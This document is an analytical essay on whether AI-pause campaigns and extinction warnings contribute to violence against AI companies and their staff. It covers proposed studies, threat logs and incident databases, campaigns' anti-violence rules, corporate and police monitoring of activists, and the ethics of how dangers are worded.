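By the usual standards, they would accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real doubling. Those standards correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula below. The numbers 0.500 and 0.471 are standard deviations, which measure how much chance affects each attack's place in the first or second period. The total number of attacks they need is about:

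[(1.96 × 0.500 + 0.84 × 0.471) ÷ (0.667 − 0.500)]² ≈ 68

One year before the campaign began and one year after would together include six attacks on average, so reaching sixty-eight would take a little more than eleven years on each side. PauseAI began in 2023, so researchers would have to count attacks from 2012 until 2034, and many other things that affect violence would change in that time. They could detect a much larger effect, such as a rise from two attacks a year to ten, with only one or two years on each side.

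These calculations all assume that one attack doesn't lead to another, but attackers imitate each other. Suppose that every two attacks directly inspired one more on average. Attacks would then come in clusters, and over long periods the variance of the count, a measure of how much it swings by chance, would be four times as large. Researchers would need about 45 years on each side instead of eleven. They could also mistake a cluster caused by publicity about the first attack for the effect of a speech or a new campaign.

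### Randomised messages

An experiment could separate the effect of a call for a pause from that of an extinction warning. Researchers would randomly divide several thousand adults into four groups. One group would read a neutral article about AI, and another would read an extinction warning. A third would read a call for a pause that didn't mention extinction, as the 2023 open letter did not. The last would read the warning and the call together. Everyone would then say whether certain acts against AI companies and their staff could be justified. Three of the competing claims make different predictions:

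| Message | If the call marks AI workers as villains | If the call gives people an outlet | If only the warning matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning alone | Possibly more approval of violence than after the neutral article | More approval than after the neutral article | More approval than after the neutral article |
| Call alone | More approval than after the neutral article | No more approval than after the neutral article | Same approval as after the neutral article |
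| Warning and call | More approval than after the warning alone | Less approval than after the warning alone | Same approval as after the warning alone |

The comparison in the bottom row matters most to the dispute about campaigns. Another group could read the warning and the call along with a passage describing AI developers as murderers. If only that group became more tolerant of violence, the increase would be due to the blame rather than the warning.

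Researchers have run similar experiments on other questions about AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a strongly divisive political issue. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plan in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis later. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, measured how fear of losing a job to automation changes workers' political views and their intentions at work. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, describes an experiment that compared opposition to data centres with opposition to warehouses, landfills and nuclear power stations. People judged the other facilities on their merits but used their answers about data centres to express their opinion of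 the whole AI industry.

The sample would have to be large because approval of violence is rare. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 3 to 4 per cent, researchers would need about 5,300 people in each of four groups, or more than 21,000 in all. With a sample the size of Battiston's, split into four, they could reliably detect a rise from 3 to about 4.4 per cent. Researchers should check participants' attention before showing them any message, because a frightening message may affect who reads carefully.

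A null result would be hard to interpret. Millions of Americans read extinction warnings in September 2026, so one more article might make little difference to people who had already made up their minds. Reading one article is also very different from spending two years on a Discord server. A second experiment could therefore vary what people do rather than what they read. Researchers could recruit adults who are frightened of AI, invite a random half of them to a local campaign's meetings, and question both halves for a year. The invited half should become less tolerant of violence if the outlet argument is right, and more tolerant if campaigns radicalise frightened people.

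Both experiments could distress people, so researchers should tell participants beforehand that the material is disturbing and explain its purpose afterwards. No message should encourage violence or give a real person's address. The risk of creating an attacker is probably tiny. Even if a warning moved one reader in ten million to violence, showing it to 20,000 people would create 0.002 attackers on average. In the year-long study, someone might reveal a plan to hurt a named person. The consent form would have to say that researchers will report such plans, although this may make some people less honest.

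### Threats before and after a pause

Researchers could detect a change in threats much sooner than a change in attacks. Suppose a company receives 40 threats a month and a pause reduces this to 30. By the same method as before, about five and a half months of records from each side of the pause's start would usually be enough to detect the drop. But one person may send 30 messages in a night, so researchers should count separate senders rather than messages.

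A useful log would record the date of each threat, the kind of employee targeted, any grievance the sender stated and whether the police found a real plan. If a pause calms people, threats from senders who fear extinction should fall at the company that paused, with no similar fall at its competitors. Threats about jobs or data centres should stay about the same. If a failed pause provokes anger, threats should rise when training resumes, especially from people who had welcomed the pause. If campaigns make villains of AI workers, threats should rise after prominent calls for a pause, even in weeks without alarming news about AI.

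Fifth, fear of AI may drive both the campaigns and the threats. In that case, both should rise after a new model or a security failure, and a call for a pause in a quiet month should have little effect on threats. Researchers would struggle to separate these explanations using the company pauses of 2026, because those pauses followed security incidents that could themselves have angered people. A pause scheduled months in advance would be much easier to study.

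Companies have mixed motives for publishing such figures, because high numbers might win public sympathy but might also frighten staff. Police records include only the threats that someone reported. An independent group could hold records from several companies and check them against police reports. The people who classify the messages should not see the dates, because someone who expects threats to fall after a pause may judge later messages more leniently.

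The log should exclude harsh criticism unless it threatens harm. Including it could lead the police to monitor other lawful critics besides the opponents of data centres whom Abrams described. Researchers should remove the names of senders and staff before sharing anything. They could publish monthly totals after a delay, without quoting the threats, so that nobody gets publicity for sending one.

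### Reconstructing individual cases

Two suspects are too few to show how often campaigns produce attackers, but a careful history could show how each man came to be a suspect. Researchers would use several kinds of records to build a timeline of each man's messages, reading, friendships, health and political activity. People's memories often change after a crime, so messages from the time are better evidence than later interviews.

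The order of events in an attacker's life would support some claims more than others. If a man had no interest in violence until he joined a campaign, then began repeating its accusations against particular executives, the critics would have a strong case. If he talked about killing before he found the campaign, the campaign probably attracted him but did not make him violent. If he turned to violence after a bill failed or he lost his friends in the group, the outlet argument would look stronger. A man who had been psychotic for months and had recently changed fixations would be weak evidence for either side.

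A case history also needs a comparison group, because thousands of people may have read the same posts as Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man charged with the firebombing. Researchers could compare him with members who joined PauseAI's server in the same month, wrote about as many messages and seemed equally frightened, but never threatened anybody. Any phrase or experience that was also common among those members would be a poor explanation of the attack.

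Interviewing Moreno-Gama or his friends before a trial could affect its outcome, so researchers should wait until the courts have finished. They would also need his consent to use medical records that the courts had not made public. The members chosen for comparison have done nothing wrong, so a published study should leave out anything that would let readers identify them. It also should not reprint the document that police say Moreno-Gama carried, because its author wanted followers.

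### A database of incidents

Nobody has a comprehensive record of anti-technology violence, and anyone building one must first decide what to include. ZNetwork's *Critics of AI Aren't Anti-Tech Extremists* objects that the label "anti-tech extremism" lumps together people with little in common, such as a teacher who doubts that AI helps pupils learn and a novelist who sues over copyright. A database should include attacks, foiled plots, sabotage and credible threats, and leave out protests, lawsuits and opinions.

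Abrams, who wrote the GNET article, distinguishes violent extremists whose whole aim is to destroy a technology or the industrial system from those for whom hostility to technology is a minor part of an older ideology. The database should record this difference and have separate motive categories for fear of extinction, lost jobs, data centres, surveillance and war. Coders should be able to choose more than one motive, or "unknown" where the evidence is poor. They should record a suspect's contact with a campaign in more detail than yes or no. At least two people should code each incident separately, and the researchers should publish how often they disagreed.

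The record should begin well before 2023. If incidents involving fear of extinction rose after that year while other anti-technology violence stayed level, that would suggest the warnings or the campaigns contributed. To separate the effect of the campaigns from that of the warnings, researchers could compare countries where the warnings were equally prominent but organised campaigns differed in size. If violence over every other kind of grievance also rose, the spread of AI itself would be a better explanation. Veilleux-Lepage makes that argument in *Beyond Misuse*, where he says AI is creating the social conditions in which political violence has historically begun.

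Counting less serious incidents as well would let researchers detect a change sooner. They need about 68 incidents, of any kind, to detect a doubling. If the database recorded 20 relevant incidents a year instead of two, they would need a little over one year of data from both before and after the pause began. But a doubling of broken windows would not show that shootings had doubled, so researchers would have to analyse serious attacks separately, and those results would take far longer.

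Publicity could make incidents appear to be increasing when they are not. As AI becomes more prominent, journalists report minor incidents that they would once have ignored, and police are quicker to record technology as a motive. Researchers could estimate this effect by checking court and company records from a few earlier years for incidents that newspapers missed. Newspapers missed many attacks on British GM crops, for example.

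A public database could also harm innocent people. Many suspects never face trial, and some who do are acquitted, so the public version should omit suspects' names, and its maintainers should correct an entry when a court rejects the alleged motive. The public version should also omit victims' addresses and details of how an attacker made a weapon.

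## What do campaigners, companies and police do to prevent violence?

Researchers may need decades to measure how a pause campaign affects the number of attacks, so campaigners, companies and police are acting on their best guesses. Campaigners ban talk of violence and try to choose their words carefully. Companies guard their staff and keep track of people they think might be dangerous. American police and intelligence offices have begun to look for possible attackers among people who oppose AI. No known study has tested whether these measures prevent attacks, and some of them might make people angrier.

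### Rules and bans

PauseAI and Stop AI both forbid violence, but Stop AI allows civil disobedience while PauseAI rejects all lawbreaking. PauseAI's rule is simpler to enforce because a moderator doesn't have to decide how far a protest may go, whereas Stop AI has to persuade its members to break some laws but never others.

PauseAI also asks its members to be respectful, act in good faith and welcome newcomers. A frightened newcomer who writes something alarming is hard to handle under these rules, because he needs both a friendly reply and a warning. By their own accounts, PauseAI and Stop AI both warned Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man charged with firebombing Sam Altman's home, but neither found out what he was thinking. A ban on violent talk stops it from spreading to other members, but it also leads someone considering violence to keep quiet. A private message asking Moreno-Gama what he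 meant might have revealed more, although few volunteers know how to judge the answer.

Campaigns can vet people before giving them a role, but this would have missed Moreno-Gama, who never had a role in PauseAI. Sam Kirchner, whom police suspected of threatening OpenAI's staff, had helped to start Stop AI, so there was nobody above him to vet him.

Stop AI says it expelled Kirchner and warned the police about him. Telling the police was probably the most useful thing any campaign did in these cases. Expulsion alone would have left him just as angry, with fewer people watching him. But members will report someone only if they trust the police to treat them as witnesses.

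### Advice on wording

Some people who work on AI risk also want speakers to choose their words more carefully. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, the nonprofit that recruits people to the field, did not think the AI safety community was to blame for the attacks on Altman's home. But he said arguments about such high stakes "can be misinterpreted as justification for extreme action" and that efforts to prevent radicalisation had to be ongoing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

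One suggestion is that campaigners state how uncertain the danger is. PauseAI does this when it cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent, which implies that humanity will probably survive. But in the same essay it quotes Altman's "lights out" remark, which gives no odds.

Speakers can also criticise institutions instead of people, as Mowshowitz urged when he asked campaigners to stop calling developers murderers. PauseAI's essay describes many people in the industry as believing they are "trapped in an AI race they cannot stop", which presents the race as the problem rather than the researchers. The organisation's chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers used to work in computing or machine learning. Frightened listeners can see from their example that AI workers can change their minds, which is a reason to talk to them. But people who are angry with an institution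 can easily look up who runs it, and they will if the accountability-gap explanation is correct.

The third piece of advice is to give listeners something lawful to do. This is hardest for speakers who predict the earliest catastrophe, because writing to a senator seems too weak a response if everyone will die within three years. These speakers could at least name a bill or hearing that comes up before the date they predict.

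### Badges, guards and an appeal for calm

During the November 2025 threat, OpenAI told employees to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with its logo, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist*. Such advice had become routine by October 2026. World Journal's *頂尖AI公司防間諜 要求員工別做「這些事」*, a Chinese-language article based on New York Post reporting, said OpenAI asks staff not to wear its logo outside the office. Anthropic has almost completely banned branded merchandise and reminds employees to hide their badges.

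The companies' rules on clothing are meant to guard against spying as well as violence, so they aren't a reliable measure of how much the companies fear attacks. OpenAI's security training warns of spies who eavesdrop in cafés, offer bribes or start romances. On 9 October police arrested a former OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device behind a television in an executives' meeting room. The clothing rules cost little and help junior staff who will never have a bodyguard, but they don't protect someone whose home address is public.

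On 15 April, five days after the firebombing, a man got past the badge reader at Anthropic's office by following an employee into the lobby. Ellis and colleagues report that he showed a guard an envelope with a top executive's name on it, said the executive was "going to be killed" and said he needed to warn someone. Nobody was hurt. The guard had to decide on the spot whether this was a threat, a delusion or a real warning.

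Protecting executives costs more. Anthropic spent $2.7 million on personal security for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others, according to the filing for its stock market listing. That is a small sum for a company of its size. But if executives become too hard to reach, an attacker may choose someone less protected, so companies also need to protect researchers and reception staff.

AI companies rely on ordinary security guards for much of their protection. Guards confronted Moreno-Gama at OpenAI's headquarters. In September 2026, the guards who patrol OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices authorised a strike over stalled pay talks. Their union's president asked who could survive in San Francisco on $22 an hour. Anthropic advised its employees to work from home.

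Altman also appealed for restraint. On the day of the attack he wrote that he sympathised with people who dislike technology and that "we should de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". An OpenAI spokesperson condemned violence against anyone, whatever their side in the debate. The appeal had little visible effect, even among Altman's allies. Within four days, a White House adviser and OpenAI's policy chief had complained about "doomers".

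### How Anthropic watches for threats

Investigative reporter Daniel Boguslaw wrote in The American Prospect in September 2026 that Anthropic was building "an extensive monitoring system" to track activists who oppose rapid AI development. He relied on job postings and a 2025 podcast interview with two of the company's security managers. One of them, Keon Ellison, described an executive's visit to a city where people were planning a protest. Samdesk, a company Anthropic pays to detect risks, gave about an hour's warning that the organisers had moved the protest forward. Anthropic took the executive by another route to a hotel's service entrance. The interview predates the attack on Altman's home, so Anthropic was already watching protests before that attack.

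The company did not reply to Boguslaw, but it had told The Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process", which lets it notice early when someone's behaviour is getting worse. The Journal found that Anthropic was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported to the police. Anthropic's posting for a related job, *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, listed activism among the global threats that the employee would track, along with terrorism, crime and nation states that target AI companies. A separate team assesses individuals and groups who may pose a risk to staff.

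Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach, and one of the managers spoke of wanting "predictive and preventative" work. But the evidence covers several different activities. Steering an executive around a crowd does little harm to the protesters, though it means the executive doesn't hear them. Tracking someone who keeps sending threats is ordinary security work, and Lubrano recommends that companies assess threats to their leaders and staff. Listing activism beside terrorism is harder to defend, because most activism is lawful. The posting doesn't show what the company does with the information.

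A man told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that he had bought a semi-automatic rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police, and he later told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking. Reporting him was reasonable because he had named a weapon and a target. But Anthropic then declined to show the police his messages, citing its own policy. That protected his privacy but made the accusation hard for officers to check.

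A company has strong reasons to report too many people, because missing an attacker would hurt it far more than raising a false alarm. A legal expert quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* expects the pressure to "over-disclose" to grow as the companies become more hated.

False alarms are almost unavoidable because attackers are so rare. Suppose 100,000 people post something violent about AI in a year and two of them later attack somebody. A method that caught both attackers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would flag about 1,000 harmless people. Anthropic's success in tracking several people before an incident is encouraging, but hard to judge without knowing how many others it was tracking.

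### "Anti-tech violent extremism"

In May 2026, WIRED described internal documents in which American officials used a new term, "anti-tech violent extremism". The documents came from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centres, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into* says they run to more than 1,000 pages. Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026) says that neither the FBI nor Homeland Security seems to have used the term in public.

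The label's wording covers only violent people, but some officials were watching for much more. Analysts in New York thought the rapid adoption of AI might lead to large protests that would "devolve into civil unrest" and extremist activity. An intelligence centre in northern Virginia listed observing and photographing AI data centres as suspicious. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, told WIRED that reports of suspicious activity are often vague and let officers see what they want to see.

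In December 2025, the fusion centre in Philadelphia issued an alert, which Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained for The Intercept and reported in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*. The centre's analysts thought violent extremists were probably interested in attacking data centres, and they treated "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk (the First Amendment protects free speech and peaceful protest). Their examples included an internet user who wanted to "burn down" data centres, references to *Dune* and a Facebook meme. They acknowledged having no specific information about plans to attack a data centre in the area.

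The general forecast looks better in hindsight. Four months later, there was a shooting at Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis. By then the Bridging Divides Initiative, a research group at Princeton University, had counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. Police were right to take the subject seriously. But the alert's indicators would have done little to help find the gunman, because huge numbers of people post jokes about *Dune* or go to noisy protests.

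In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor apologised because the state's homeland security office had paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking. Critics have long complained that fusion centres, which spread after the attacks of September 2001, stop few plots and cast suspicion on many lawful protesters.

In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called for more federal protection for AI. It wants AI officially designated "critical infrastructure", like dams and hospitals, because so many other essential services now depend on it. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reported that the designation would help companies and federal agencies share information about American citizens. His unnamed sources said its main use would be to watch critics of AI, but there are also obvious reasons to protect a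 data centre that hospitals rely on. Boguslaw also wrote the WIRED report, so much of what the public knows about this monitoring comes from one journalist, although Sledge and Biddle worked from a document of their own.

### Would surveillance make the danger worse?

Lubrano thinks that both overreaction and inaction help extremists. He proposes that governments learn more about the threat, protect infrastructure and people who might be targets, and engage with peaceful critics instead of treating them as suspects. He includes people who fear extinction from AI, and even radicals who want to dismantle modern technology by lawful means. Many anti-technology extremists already believe that technology exists to watch and control people. If the police watch someone because he criticised AI, they give him evidence for that belief.

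He also criticises the American government's new counter-terrorism strategy, which makes far-left terrorism a top priority. Some people on the far right are hostile to technology too, and some attackers have no clear ideology, so officers who look only on the left will miss some dangerous people.

No known study shows that monitoring has pushed a critic of AI towards violence. The historical cases that support the fear, such as the killings at Sharpeville and the ban on the African National Congress, involved far harsher repression than an internal bulletin. But monitoring does another kind of harm, even if nobody becomes an extremist. Stop AI's members went to the police about Kirchner. Campaigners who expect the police to treat them all as potential terrorists will hesitate to do the same.

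Abrams recommends a narrow focus on signs of violent intent, together with policies that respond to public concerns. Fourteen states were considering moratoriums on data centres when she wrote in June. Her standard fits what is known of Moreno-Gama better than the fusion centres' indicators do. He had reportedly talked about "Luigi-ing" executives, but he is not known to have photographed a data centre or joined a protest. Even her standard would have produced false alarms, since many people joked about Luigi Mangione, but it would have directed attention to talk of killing rather than politics.

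### How far should a speaker soften a warning she believes?

The question is easy for people who think the extinction warnings are false, because they believe the warnings frighten people for nothing and even one attack is too many. It is hard only for someone who thinks the warnings are true, which is why the two sides so rarely persuade each other about tone.

Suppose a researcher believes there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone. She can say "10 per cent" instead of "we are all going to die", leave out insults and mention a bill that might help. These choices don't make her warning less accurate, so they are worth making even if they reduce the risk of violence only slightly. But if she called the danger merely "serious" and hoped nobody asked for the number, voters and politicians who might have acted on her real opinion would never hear it.

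Eliezer Yudkowsky can't honestly follow all of this advice. He is nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, so he would be lying if he gave a lower probability. He does condemn violence and ask for laws, but he can't make his message much less frightening without changing its content.

A speaker could also defend a frightening warning by estimating how many lives it could save. In a world of eight billion people, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, far more than a few attackers would probably kill. But someone planning an attack could make a similar calculation. The warning is easier to justify because, unlike an attack, it leaves other people free to check the claim, reject it or act on it through the law.

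Executives have another reason to speak plainly about AI's dangers. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the big AI companies work with new models weeks before the public does, and have early training data on later ones months ahead. If their leaders kept quiet, the public might not learn of a danger until it was much closer. But these leaders are also spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, so critics dismiss their warnings as hypocrisy or marketing. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) says the companies partly created the hostility through years of talk about bioweapons, mass unemployment and extinction.

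Amodei disagrees. In a post that Boguslaw quotes, he accepted that the public has a negative view of AI but doubted that warnings were the main cause. He instead blamed "a crisis of trust". An Anthropic survey, cited by Abrams, found that only 15 per cent of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. That confirms the distrust but doesn't explain it, and hearing a company describe its own product as a possible catastrophe could easily be one of the causes. Still, if executives hid what they believe and the public found out, people would trust them even less.

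### How far may critics use an attack?

People can reasonably question campaigners' language after someone has thrown a firebomb. Brooke Jenkins, the San Francisco district attorney, asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" in discussions of AI, and she didn't blame any particular group in that remark. Critics can also name specific phrases they think are dangerous, as long as they have some evidence that the phrases contributed to violence and apply the same standard to people they agree with.

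Few critics pass the second test. Anyone who blames pause campaigns for Moreno-Gama's attack should also blame Amodei, whose estimate of the danger Moreno-Gama reportedly cited, and should blame the residents who opposed the Indianapolis data centre for the shots at Gibson's door. Most people can see that those residents had a right to object to a building in their district, and citizens who petition for a pause have the same right. After Moreno-Gama's attack, PauseAI argued that peaceful movements like its own make people safer. That may be true, but the argument also serves PauseAI's interests.

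Blaming a whole movement for one person's crime could make the next crime harder to prevent. If any contact with an attacker is enough to discredit a campaign, its leaders have a reason to turn away the most frightened people, who may have nowhere safer to go. They also have a reason not to report members to the police. When Stop AI reported Kirchner, it helped the police look for a man it believed was dangerous, but many people then heard of the group only in connection with a threat to OpenAI. To avoid that publicity, another campaign might expel such a member and tell nobody.
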